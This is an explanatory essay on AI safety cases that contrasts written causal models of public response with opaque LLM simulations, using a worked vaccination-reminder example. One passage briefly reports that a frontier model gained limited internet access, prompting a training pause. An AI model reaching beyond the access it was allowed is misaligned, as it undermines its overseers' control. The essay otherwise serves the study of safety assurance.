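# Explicit and Implicit Models of Social Response in AI Safety Cases: What Can Be Audited

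## Safety cases and the social predictions inside them

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore oil platforms have written them for decades, usually to satisfy a regulator. AI researchers and companies are now adapting the practice to frontier AI, the most capable current general-purpose AI systems. Some AI systems influence very many people at once through advice, recommendations, reminders and persuasion, and whether these systems do harm depends partly on what those people then do. The safety case for such a system therefore contains a forecast of human behaviour, whether or not its writers meant to make one.

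The forecast comes from a social-response model, a model that predicts how people or institutions will react to an action or a system. Some of these models are explicit. Their builders write down the variables, the causal links between them and the numerical values, and a reviewer can change these one by one. Others are implicit, such as a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on vast quantities of text to predict the next word. An LLM contains much information about how people behave, but that information is stored in billions of weights, and nobody can read the model's assumptions from them. Researchers disagree about whether a safety case may rely on an implicit model, and their answers depend on what they think a safety case is supposed to do.

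### What goes into a safety case

A much-cited definition of a safety case comes from the UK's Defence Standard 00-56. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard asks for an argument that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) calls a safety case a structured, defensible argument. The word "defensible" matters because someone is supposed to challenge the argument.

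Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, divide a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. The objective is the claim that the developer has to establish. In the paper's sketch, which is only an illustration, the claim is that the system has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The argument is that the system could not do such damage even if it tried, because it lacks each of a list of dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes test results and reports from outside experts who tried to make the system misbehave. The scope describes the system, who will have access to it, and the assumptions that the rest of the case depends on, such as how people will use the system and how well the safeguards will work. The sketch also allows for a year of improvement in the techniques that get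 more out of a finished model, and the developer has to write a new case beyond that allowance.

A reviewer starts by presuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade the reviewer otherwise. To do this, the developer has to show that the risk is low enough in the setting where the system will run. Evidence that the design follows a standard or that the testers used the latest methods is not enough, because the claim is about outcomes. When the setting includes a million people, those outcomes include how they react.

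### From Windscale to frontier AI

The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases, in 1965, in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. Regulators were moving from prescribing rules to setting goals, reasoning that operators know best how to meet a goal in their own plant and that written rules lag behind a fast-changing industry. Other industries followed, generally after a disaster. Habli and colleagues list the Piper Alpha oil platform explosion of 1988 and the railway accidents at King's Cross (1987) and Clapham (1988). High-rise housing was added most recently, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. According to Buhl and colleagues, aviation, which writers on AI often cite with nuclear power as the model to follow, adopted safety cases later.

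The evidence that safety cases work is weaker than their history suggests. Most practitioners think they are effective, but Habli and colleagues concede that industries adopt them because they seem sensible, without conclusive evidence that they are useful. They also mention the Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The review of that loss drew attention to how a safety case can become paperwork that does little for safety.

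Frontier AI developers have moved towards safety cases in stages. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce "structured safety documentation" before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. This requirement falls short of a full safety case, which OpenAI described as an "aspirational north star". The company acknowledged that it would be hard to make safety cases as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a blog post on the same week's events, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that the plan would be enough but judged that full implementation would put OpenAI far ahead of present practice.

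OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models that month, after one of them gained limited internet access. It resumed on 1 October, three days after the statement. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), attributes the restart to tighter security and a ban on internet access, and does not mention a completed safety case. By 18 November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), its leaders have since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability threshold, but left open how to enforce this.

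The September guidelines have little to do with the public. They cover only reinforcement-learning training and leave out deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Much of the research literature has a similar gap. Habli and colleagues observe that frontier safety cases have mostly examined a model's capabilities without considering any particular setting where people will use it. They object that a capability does no harm by itself. For example, a model that could help a novice make a known biological agent becomes dangerous when a novice has hostile intent and access to the materials.

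### Where a prediction about people enters

Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that safety assurance begins with a boundary between the system, usually whatever the designer controls, and its environment. The designer then argues that the system is safe under stated environmental conditions, called the operational design domain. The public is outside the boundary but reacts to the system, so the system can change the conditions under which the designer claimed it was safe.

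People's responses to a system can invalidate conclusions drawn from sound tests of it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car that travels a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. An engineer may infer that the failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. If human drivers then get used to such cars and start driving more aggressively around them, that inference may no longer hold, even though the car has not changed.

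The people whose behaviour a safety case must predict are sometimes staff. Habli and colleagues describe intensive-care nurses whose written procedure requires a prescription before they give a drug. In an emergency, the nurses may act on a doctor's verbal instruction and get the prescription afterwards. An AI system that requires an electronic prescription would remove that flexibility, and a safety case that modelled only the written procedure would miss the danger.

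Safety cases can also include predictions about how institutions react. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) assumes that a developer needs one month to notice a growing risk and change its deployment, and describes that figure in a footnote as an arbitrary stand-in. The figure may well be wrong, but a reviewer who finds it optimistic can substitute three months and see whether the argument still holds.

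Any safety claim depends on what its writers thought of. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) defines such a claim as covering all *foreseen* states of the system and its environment, given the assumptions and the system model behind the analysis. The claim therefore doesn't cover a public reaction that nobody foresaw.

### A million vaccination reminders

Suppose a health service wants an AI system to write and send vaccination reminders to one million people. The safety case claims that the system will not lower the share of these people who get vaccinated by more than 1 percentage point, or 10,000 people. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) would classify this as a comparative argument, because the safety claim rests on a comparison with a baseline, in this case the same million people without the reminders.

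The messages will persuade some readers. Others may learn that a machine wrote them and react by postponing or refusing the appointment. To find out which effect is larger, the developer runs an LLM simulation, in which a large language model answers or acts as people would. The model plays several thousand recipients with and without the message, and the developer compares the results. The simulated net effect is +0.4 points, or 4,000 extra vaccinations.

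That result satisfies the claim by a wide margin. But the output is a single number, with no record of whether any simulated recipient found out who wrote the message. Persuasion may have added 0.9 points and backlash subtracted 0.5, or persuasion may have added 0.4 and the simulation left out backlash. In the second case, a real backlash of more than 1.4 points would make the claim false, and the simulation's output would not have indicated this risk.

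### What people do and what a reminder changes

Predictions of what people will do can be very accurate and still mislead us about what an intervention changes. Suppose clinics used to send reminders only to patients who had already missed an appointment, and 60% of the reminded patients got vaccinated, compared with 75% of the rest. A model trained on these records will correctly predict a lower vaccination rate for patients who got a reminder. Someone who mistook the 15-point gap for the effect of reminders would conclude that they do great harm. But if only 58% of the reminded patients would have got vaccinated without a reminder, the reminders raised their vaccination rate by two points.

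The quantity that matters is the treatment effect, the difference an intervention makes to an outcome compared with not intervening. In the usual notation of causal inference it is

P(vaccinated | do(send)) − P(vaccinated | do(not send)),

where "do" marks an action taken on people, as opposed to a fact observed about them. The records give only P(vaccinated | reminded), which mixes the effect of the message with the reasons for sending it. Nobody can both receive and not receive the same message, so researchers have to compare groups, and the cleanest way to form the groups is by lot.

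The claim in the reminder case is about a treatment effect. Dalrymple and colleagues expect a model of the world to describe effects of this kind, meaning what would happen "as a result of a given output from the AI". They separate this from checking the outputs themselves. A reviewer can establish that every message is polite and medically accurate without learning anything about how many people go to the clinic because of it.

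When the effect of a message is small, a simulation can forecast uptake accurately and still get the effect wrong. Forecasting uptake to within 2 points, both with and without the message, would be impressive for a forecast of human behaviour. But the difference between the two forecasts could still be off by as much as 4 points, which is ten times the predicted effect and four times the margin in the claim. The errors will often cancel, because a model that overrates people's diligence will overrate it in both groups. An error about backlash cannot cancel, because only the people who get the message can react against it.

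### What an auditor wants to examine

Whatever the law obliges the developer to hand over, an auditor faced with the figure of +0.4 will want to examine its assumptions, its uncertainty and its sensitivity. An explicit model makes it easier to see what each of these involves. Here is a very small one, with invented values:

effect = a − q × d

*a* is the gain from persuasion, averaged over everyone who gets the message, *q* is the share of recipients who learn that a machine wrote it, and *d* is the fall in uptake among those who learn this. With *a* at 0.9 points, *q* at 10% and *d* at 5 points, the effect is 0.9 − (0.10 × 5) = +0.4 points, the same value the LLM simulation returned.

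The assumptions are whatever has to be true for the prediction to hold. An explicit model can still be bad, but an auditor can see what it includes and what it leaves out. This model includes a backlash, but it has no term for, for example, recipients who tell their neighbours or people who distrust the next campaign because of this one.

Uncertainty quantification means stating how far a prediction may be wrong, as a range or a probability distribution. If the evidence only places *q* between 5% and 20%, and *d* between 2 and 8 points, the effect could be anywhere from −0.7 to +0.8 (holding *a* fixed). The claim still holds, even though the effect could be positive or negative. A developer can also get a range from an LLM simulation by running it a hundred times, but that range measures how much the answers vary between runs. It can be narrow even if every run omits the same factor.

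The whole model may also be wrong, and Dalrymple and colleagues show how to include that possibility in the final claim. If the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a proof of safety over *n* steps in the model implies a real-world probability of safety of at least (1 − ε)^n^. With a 1% chance of error per week, a proof covering a year of weekly messages guarantees only about a 59% probability of safety.

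Sensitivity analysis means varying the assumptions to see which of them change the conclusion. If *d* stays at 5 points, the claim fails once more than 38% of recipients learn who wrote the messages, which could happen through one widely read news story. The auditor now knows to ask about publicity, and that a small error in *a* hardly matters. With the LLM simulation, the auditor can reword the prompt so that the simulated recipients know a machine wrote the message, and see whether the number changes. This is worth doing, but it varies only the model's input, while the model's assumptions about people who hear such news stay in its weights.

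### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose AI systems that come with a quantitative guarantee of safety. The guarantee is built from a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification (which effects are acceptable) and a verifier (which shows that, according to the model, the system meets the specification). They favour written models because every safety strategy rests on assumptions about the world, and a written model exposes them. They also rank ways of obtaining a world model from 0 to 5, which is one way to mark the scale from implicit to explicit models.

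| Level | World model, after Dalrymple and colleagues | What it could mean for the reminders |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data and the implementation | Testing the wording of messages and never modelling the recipients |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The LLM simulation that returned +0.4 |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to specific human-made models | A program that proposes many accounts of how people respond, tested against published research on vaccination |
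| 3 | Causal models, possibly machine-generated, that human experts have audited in full | A fuller version of the formula above, after specialists have checked every term |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law | Nothing that anyone could supply for human readers |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A rule about the software alone, such as a cap on messages per person |

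The levels are ranked by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. From level 0 to level 3, this order matches how explicit the world model is, but the match doesn't hold for the whole scale, since levels 0 and 5 both do without a world model. Using an LLM does not determine whether a model is explicit. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss having language models write world models as programs that people can read, and they place the result at level 2, 3 or possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it. An LLM that plays the recipients is an implicit model of them, but if it drafts the formula instead, the formula is an explicit model.

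The paper sorts the levels into those that can support a guarantee, those that may, depending on details still open, and those that cannot. According to the paper, the relevant parts of a world model should be open to audit or to monitoring while the system runs, and experimental tests alone are not enough for a high-assurance guarantee. It also notes that many machine-learning methods are prone to being confidently wrong in novel situations. An LLM simulation of a public that has never received machine-written reminders is at a disadvantage on all three points.

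The same paper describes it as "dubious to presuppose" a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate, and it allows a system to combine strong models of its engineering with weaker models of its social surroundings. To stay interpretable without predicting people closely, it suggests specifying a set of possible behaviours and requiring the safety claim to hold for every one of them. For the reminders, that could mean letting *q* take any value up to 100%. The worst case is then 0.9 − 5 = −4.1 points, and the claim fails. A developer who wanted to keep the claim could send the messages to only 200,000 of the million people, which would limit the worst case to −0.82 points across the whole population but give up most of the benefit.

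## The case for requiring an explicit causal model

On one view, a developer who wants to send machine-written reminders to a million people should have to write down each causal step by which the messages affect them, and quantify each one. A simulated result of +0.4 points would not be enough to justify sending the messages, however well the simulator has predicted other things. Part of the argument for this view comes from economics, where researchers had to decide fifty years ago how much weight to give a good forecasting record.

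### When people adjust to a new policy

In the 1960s and early 1970s, economists fitted large systems of equations to national statistics, then used them to forecast the economy and to simulate policies that no government had yet tried. In many of the simulations, a country could keep unemployment lower by accepting permanently higher inflation, a trade-off known as the Phillips curve. In 1976 Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that such simulations could provide no useful information about what the policies would do. He accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, but thought this was no evidence that the simulations were accurate.

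The equations summarise what people did under past policies. People chose those actions partly by looking ahead, and what they expected depended on the policy of the time. If the policy changes, their expectations change, then their actions, and then the coefficients in the equations. The standard model had the form

next state = F(current state, policy, θ, random shocks),

where θ stands for the fitted coefficients. To simulate a new policy, economists changed the policy term and left θ alone. Lucas replaced θ with θ(λ), where λ describes the rule that the policymaker follows, so that a new rule also brings new coefficients. This argument is now called the Lucas critique.

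Lucas used the Phillips curve to show how a real pattern in the data can disappear when a government tries to exploit it. Sellers see the price of their own goods immediately but have to guess the general price level. When all prices rise faster than sellers expected, each seller mistakes part of the rise for stronger demand for its own goods, and produces more. In simplified form,

output above trend = b × (actual inflation − expected inflation).

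Suppose *b* is 0.5 and people expect 2% inflation. A year of 4% inflation then raises output 1% above trend. An economist who has data only from years when people expected 2% will find a stable relation, and may recommend 4% inflation every year. But once people expect 4%, the bracket is zero and the extra output disappears. The coefficient *b* can change too. If the general price level becomes more volatile, sellers infer less from a rise in their own price, and *b* falls.

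The forecasting record had hidden this weakness because forecasters kept refitting their equations and correcting for recent errors. This let their models follow a slow drift in behaviour without anyone understanding its cause. Lucas pointed out that if coefficients drift at random, small errors in short-term forecasts are compatible with unlimited uncertainty about a policy's long-run effects. Policymakers also cannot count on the drift being slow. When a government announces a temporary surcharge on income tax, households that expect their income to recover keep spending, so they immediately spend a larger share of their disposable income.

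New policies are especially hard to assess. Lucas thought the potential stimulus from a 1962 investment tax credit might be several times larger than the published estimates implied. The effect depended on what companies believed about future tax policy, and because the credit was new, he thought it difficult or perhaps impossible to work out what they had believed.

Machine-written reminders are new in the same way. Suppose the developer's evidence comes from reminders that nurses wrote. A patient who got one could reasonably infer that somebody had looked at their medical record and was concerned. Patients can't infer this from a message that a machine sends to everybody every month, and those who realise this may stop acting on the reminders. Records from when nurses wrote the reminders don't show this change, and a large language model trained on text about nurses' reminders could miss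 it too.

Lucas attacked explicit models, so his critique does not endorse every written model. An explicit model that assumed that a machine's reminder has the same effect as a nurse's would fail in the way he described. But Lucas could make his objection because he could read the equations, point to a coefficient, and ask whether people would still behave that way under the new policy. A reviewer of the LLM simulation cannot do this because it has no such coefficient to examine.

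Economists have also turned the critique on Lucas. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman credits Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon with showing that the method Lucas and Thomas Sargent favoured for evaluating policy is open to the same objection, and he proposes also modelling the policymaker's choices. Keynesian economists questioned whether changes in policy regime really explained the inflation and unemployment of the 1970s. The critique shows that a fitted relation can break, but how much it breaks varies from case to case. Whether writing down the structure makes predictions transfer better is an empirical question.

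### Assumptions without a model

Dalrymple, Skalse and their co-authors reach a similar position from safety engineering. They argue that every safety strategy depends on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, so critics who may say the world is too complicated to model would be objecting to all of them. For example, a developer who relies on tests believes that the test inputs are similar enough to what the system will meet in use. They recommend assuming that this similarity will not last, because the use of powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented situations.

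A developer who relies on the figure of +0.4 is assuming that recipients react like the people whose words the language model learned from, that they find out who wrote the messages about as often as the simulated recipients do, and that the twentieth message works roughly as the first one did. The developer may never have considered these assumptions, and nothing in the simulation's output would prompt a reviewer to ask about them.

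Dalrymple and colleagues add that if nobody can build a model accurate enough to ensure that a system meets a specification, then presumably nobody can ensure that it does. This seems right for safety cases, because a system might be safe by luck, but a safety case has to show that it is safe. They also argue that any AI system able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would prove that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This argument helps less with the vaccination reminders, because a backlash against them needs no planning and could happen in a society that nobody can predict.

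Learned models can predict well and still lack the parts that a safety argument needs. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, observes that most current world models leave operating assumptions, uncertainty bounds and causal links outside the model. She says this is because the models are designed to predict, and she expects future systems to build on the same research.

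Outsiders can also contest assumptions that are written down. Dalrymple and colleagues describe industries in which the developer must specify every assumption it needs to deduce that its system meets the required risk threshold, and the regulator and society at large can then challenge those assumptions. They consider this necessary for democratic oversight, since the public can't have much say over a system if the procedures for specifying and evaluating it are opaque.

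The paper's historical evidence for theory comes from bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theoretical understanding of civil engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. The comparison makes modeling the public look more promising than it is, because engineers could draw on mechanics, and no theory of how people react to machine-written messages comes close to that. Still, even a weak theory is easier to correct if it is written down.

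### The reminder calculation

The small formula for the reminders can be made a little more detailed by splitting the gain from persuasion into the people who read the message and what reading does to them:

effect = r × g − q × d

*r* is the share of recipients who read the message, and *g* is the gain in uptake among those readers. As before, *q* is the share who learn that a machine wrote it, and *d* is the drop in uptake among them. In a new invented example, *r* is 0.5, *g* is 3 points, *q* is 0.2 and *d* is 6 points. The effect is 1.5 − 1.2 = +0.3 points, or 3,000 extra vaccinations among a million people. The safety case allows a loss of up to 1 point.

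Suppose read receipts show that *r* is 0.5, but the other evidence only narrows *g* to between 1 and 4 points, *q* to between 0.1 and 0.4, and *d* to between 2 and 10 points.

| What changes | Lowest effect | Highest effect | Does the claim hold throughout? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *g* alone, from 1 to 4 | −0.7 | +0.8 | Yes |
| *q* alone, from 0.1 to 0.4 | −0.9 | +0.9 | Yes |
| *d* alone, from 2 to 10 | −0.5 | +1.1 | Yes |
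| All three together | −3.5 | +1.8 | No |

The claim holds if only one of the three values is at its pessimistic end, but fails if any two are. A developer who varied one number at a time would therefore report that the claim passes every test. With all three values at their pessimistic ends, the effect is 0.5 − 4 = −3.5 points, or 35,000 fewer vaccinations, which is more than three times the permitted loss.

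With *r* and *g* at their central values, the claim fails once *q* × *d* exceeds 2.5 points. That could happen if 25% of recipients learned about the machine and uptake among them fell by slightly more than 10 points, or if 40% learned and uptake among them fell by slightly more than 6.25 points. The reviewer and the developer only have to agree on whether the product could plausibly exceed 2.5, not on *q* and *d* separately. The developer's own ranges allow it to reach 4.

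The reviewer can also dispute where the numbers came from. A read receipt shows only that someone opened a message, and they may not have read it. If the developer estimated *d* by asking people how they would feel about a machine-written reminder, their answers may not match what they would do on the day of an appointment. The reviewer can also question the central values. Those for *g* and *q* are on the favourable side of the midpoints of their ranges, and if all three values were at the midpoint, the effect would be −0.25. The choice might be justified, but the developer would have to explain it. Explicit models can also contain choices that are harder to spot.

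A reviewer can also challenge the form of the equation, which treats the gain from reading and the loss from learning about the machine as separate effects that add up. That would be wrong if, for example, people who learn about the machine stop reading the messages, because *r* would then fall as *q* rises. A reviewer who suspects this can ask for another term and recalculate the result.

Lucas thought that people's responses become predictable only when they understand the policy, so governments wishing to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence". This suggests changing the plan so that the health service tells everybody that a machine writes the reminders. Then *q* is 1 and no longer uncertain, and the claim holds only if the drop is at most 2.5 points (at the central values of *r* and *g*). If the drop were still 6 points, the effect would be −4.5.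 People may react less strongly to being told than to finding out, but the developer would need evidence of that before relying on it.

### Explicit risk models for AI

Some researchers are already building larger models of this kind for AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) define risk modelling as scenario building combined with risk estimation. A scenario sets out the causal steps from a source of danger to a harm, and the estimate gives the likelihood of the scenario and the severity of the harm. They insist on both because scenarios alone do not help anyone decide between options, and people who estimate risks without building scenarios tend to cover whatever happens to be measurable.

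Engineers have standard ways to draw the steps. An event tree starts from an event, such as sending a reminder, and branches into what may follow. A fault tree starts from an unwanted outcome, such as a fall in uptake of more than 1 point, and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. The reminder formula is a small event tree, with one branch for persuasion and one for backlash.

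Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, turn scenarios into risk estimates in six steps. They choose representative scenarios and break each into quantities that someone can estimate. They estimate the risk without AI, select indicators of what an AI system can do (such as its score on a test), and ask experts how a given score would change each quantity. Finally, they combine these estimates into an overall estimate of risk.

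Their most developed application is cybercrime, where the quantities are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage from a success. In an invented example, 100 groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million of damage, so the expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI assistance raised the success rate to 4%, the expected damage would double.

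The experts follow a structured procedure, a modified form of the Delphi method. For each quantity, they estimate a most likely value and a range, because there is too little data to calculate the value directly. A Monte Carlo simulation then repeatedly draws a value for every quantity from distributions fitted to those estimates and calculates the annual damage. The output is a statement of the form "X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage".

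We can apply the same process to the reminder formula. If every value in the three ranges is equally likely and the values vary independently, the claim fails in about 21% of draws. This figure is more informative than the single worst case of −3.5, but it assumes that all values are equally likely, which the ranges alone don't justify.

Numbers also make errors and disagreements easier to locate. Murray and colleagues point out that a prediction of "significantly" higher damage is hard to falsify. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures barely change, its builders know it needs fixing. In the reminder case, two experts who both call the backlash risk "moderate" may discover that one means a *d* of 3 points and the other means 9.

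Bayesian networks represent how causes depend on one another. The modeller draws each variable as a node, with arrows from causes to effects, and assigns a probability to each value of a node, given the values of its causes. A network for the reminders could include a node for a critical news story, with arrows to both *q* and *d*. Suppose such a story has a 10% chance of appearing. Without the story, *q* is 0.15 and *d* is 4 points, so the effect is +0.9. With it, *q* is 0.5 and *d* is 8 points, so the effect is −2.5. The average is still +0.56, but the claim fails when the story appears. If a journalist then calls the press office and the chance of a story rises to 60%, the expected effect falls to about −1.1.

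Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find that Bayesian networks are better at showing how variables depend on each other, while scenario-based models give more operational detail. A standard Bayesian network cannot contain a loop, so it could not directly represent a backlash that attracts news coverage and so causes more backlash. Its probability tables also grow quickly as causes are added. A node with ten causes, each either present or absent, needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations.

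Both groups intend risk models to support safety cases. Touzet and colleagues outline a system in which developers build the models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with preset limits. Jackson and colleagues would use the models' causal pathways and estimates as evidence in a safety case's argument about deployment.

### Problems that risk modellers have not solved

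Jackson and colleagues drew their list of open problems partly from a workshop with 22 experts. They focused on catastrophic misuse and loss of control, not on public reactions to AI systems. Murray and colleagues aim to cover harmful manipulation, but they don't claim that their method works for diffuse risks that build up through cascading effects, such as disruption of the labour market. A gradual loss of trust in health messages would probably be a diffuse risk too. Several of the problems that Jackson and colleagues list still affect the reminders.

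Most current risk models treat their quantities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. It clearly isn't justified for the reminders, since one hostile news story could raise both *q* and *d*. If those two values rise and fall together, the chance that the claim fails increases from about 21% to about 33%, even with the same ranges. Modelling all such connections soon becomes impractical because ten quantities form 45 pairs, and estimating how each pair is related can introduce more uncertainty than it removes.

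Most models are also static. They describe one attack against one set of defences, while real attackers and defenders keep adapting. A model of the reminders would have to account for a health service that rewrites its messages after complaints and patients who have already read ten of them. The experts discussed updating models more often, or simulating many interacting agents, but worried that the field lacks the resources to keep up.

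More detail would not necessarily help. The workshop participants doubted that current data could justify very complex models, and a long calculation based on poor evidence can look more accurate than it is. Experts who understand both AI and the relevant field are scarce, and interviewing them properly takes time and money. Some researchers have therefore asked language models for estimates instead. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but warn that it is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks are being assessed. A developer who asked an LLM for values of *q* and *d* would be putting opaque numbers into an explicit equation.

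Validation is harder still, because the catastrophes in AI risk models have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Insurers, by contrast, can compare a model of floods with flood records. The reminders are also easier to validate, since a health service could send them to a randomly chosen group and measure uptake. Jackson and colleagues suggest using randomised trials to check parts of a model when nobody can check the whole, and such a trial could supply *g*. It would reveal less about *q*, because a small trial is unlikely to attract the news coverage that a national campaign might.

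Coverage is the most serious problem for a safety case. A risk model includes only the scenarios its builders selected, so its total may be a lower bound on the risk. Jackson and colleagues say this makes such models less suitable for safety assurance, where upper bounds and worst cases matter most. The reminder claim, that the loss will not exceed 1 point, is an upper bound. Adding up the known ways to lose vaccinations can establish it only if the developer can also argue that nothing important is missing.

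Advocates of explicit models can accept nearly all of this and still prefer them, because an LLM simulation may also ignore dependencies or leave out scenarios, and its output would not show which ones. Jackson and colleagues propose keeping a register of a model's assumptions, with the evidence for each and the confidence in it, and updating the model when new information undermines one. For the reminders, the developer could record that *q* depends on low press interest and review it when a newspaper publishes its first article, which would be difficult if nobody had identified the assumption.

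### People as a set of possible behaviours

A more basic objection is that nobody can write a model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues largely agree, remarking that such a model would itself amount to an artificial general intelligence and that interpretability and accuracy may sometimes fundamentally conflict. They therefore suggest that a safety claim should hold for a whole set of possible behaviours.

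The idea of nondeterminism comes from computer science. A nondeterministic program may move from its current state to any of several next states, and its designer does not say how likely each one is. Similarly, the modeller lists what people might do without assigning a probability to each behaviour. A listed behaviour can itself involve chance. For example, the modeller could specify that a recipient who learns about the machine will drop out with a probability between 2% and 10%, without choosing a value within that range.

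For the reminders, the three ranges already define such a set. The effect gets worse as *q* and *d* rise and as *g* falls, so checking the whole set takes a single calculation at the worst corner, where *q* and *d* are highest and *g* is lowest. The claim fails there, at −3.5 points, so the safety case fails too, even though most combinations in the set are acceptable. The developer can't reply that the worst corner is unlikely, because the method assigns no probabilities.

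The set would have to be narrow enough to keep *q* × *d* at or below 1.5 when *g* is at its minimum of 1 point, whereas the current ranges allow 4. Evidence that *d* is never above 3.75 points would be enough, even if 40% of recipients learned about the machine. So would evidence that *q* never exceeds 15%, even if *d* were 10 points. The developer would then have to give good reasons for ruling out the most damaging behaviour, which is often easier than predicting how people will behave but still requires knowledge about them.

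A set of allowed behaviours is too wide when it includes behaviour that would make every useful version of the system fail. If any recipient may do anything, the set includes a million people refusing vaccination on the same day, and only a system that sends no messages can meet the claim. Specifying behaviour person by person makes this problem worse, because a set that allows each person to refuse also allows everyone to refuse together, unless the modeller limits how many can do so. The argument then depends mostly on that limit, which needs good evidence. People who read the same news do not decide independently, so the modeller can't assume that extreme reactions will mostly average out across a million of them.

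A narrower set creates the opposite danger, that real people will do something outside it. Widening the ranges does not protect against effects the equation leaves out, such as recipients telling their neighbours.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest watching for signs that the world model is wrong while the system runs, and switching to a trustworthy backup if they appear. They would also allow a system to run for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or shut down. The health service could survey recipients every week and go back to letters from nurses before *q* reached 15%, the level at which the claim still holds for every *g* and *d* in the ranges. But people could still hear about the messages after the service stopped sending them, so it would have to switch well below 15%. It would have to predict how quickly the news spreads to decide how far below.

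## The case for accepting an opaque model on its record

Writing down a formula showed the developer of the vaccination reminders which numbers mattered, but the developer still had to guess most of them. Another approach is to judge a model by how often its predictions have been right instead of by its assumptions. On this view, the LLM simulation that returned +0.4 points could support a safety case even though nobody can read its assumptions, as long as it has a good enough record of predicting similar effects.

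### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

The philosophical argument for this view began with scientific computer simulations. In *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009), Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know everything about it that is relevant to whether its results should be believed. He called it *essentially* opaque if human limits make it impossible for anyone to know all of this. A weather simulation performs more steps than anyone could check in a lifetime, so more study would not remove its opacity. Scientists believe its results anyway, which raises the question of what justifies their belief.

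In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism. It adapts Alvin Goldman's theory that a person has good grounds for a belief if it came from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People had good grounds for trusting their eyes long before anyone understood the retina. Durán and Formanek argue that a person may likewise believe the result of a reliable simulation without following the computation.

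"Grounds for Trust" (Durán and Formanek, 2018) lists four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable. Its builders can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that the results match measurements. They can also vary the model to see whether the result holds, point to earlier successes and failures, and draw on expert knowledge. An LLM simulation has less of this evidence than a weather simulation, because nobody chose equations for human behaviour that an expert could assess. The case for relying on it therefore depends mostly on comparisons with real outcomes.

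In Goldman's reliabilism, a person can have good grounds for a belief without knowing that the process behind it is reliable. But a developer making a safety case has to persuade a sceptical reviewer that the model is reliable. The record therefore needs auditing to establish who chose the past cases, whether anyone left out failures, and whether the forecasts came before the outcomes.

The reviewer also has to decide which record counts. Philosophers call this the generality problem, and Earl Conee and Richard Feldman pressed it against reliabilism in 1998. The figure of +0.4 can be described as the output of a language model, of one version of that model, or of that version given a particular prompt and asked to predict vaccinations after a text message. Each description picks out a different set of past forecasts, with a different success rate. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in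 *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?*, had two OpenAI models forecast the effects in a large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation between forecasts and results was 0.89 for GPT-4, 0.07 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and 0.87 for a group of 119 human experts. A reviewer who accepted a record for "OpenAI's models" would have trusted GPT-3.5 as much as GPT-4.

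### Reactions that no modeller thought of

The practical argument is that an implicit model may capture reactions missing from an explicit one. Suppose some recipients take the message for a scam because it comes from an unknown number and contains a link. They delete it, and some of them ignore the next genuine letter too. The reminder formula has no term for this, so it sets the effect to zero. A large language model was trained on many accounts of people receiving suspicious messages, so some of its simulated recipients might delete the reminder even if nobody asked about scams.

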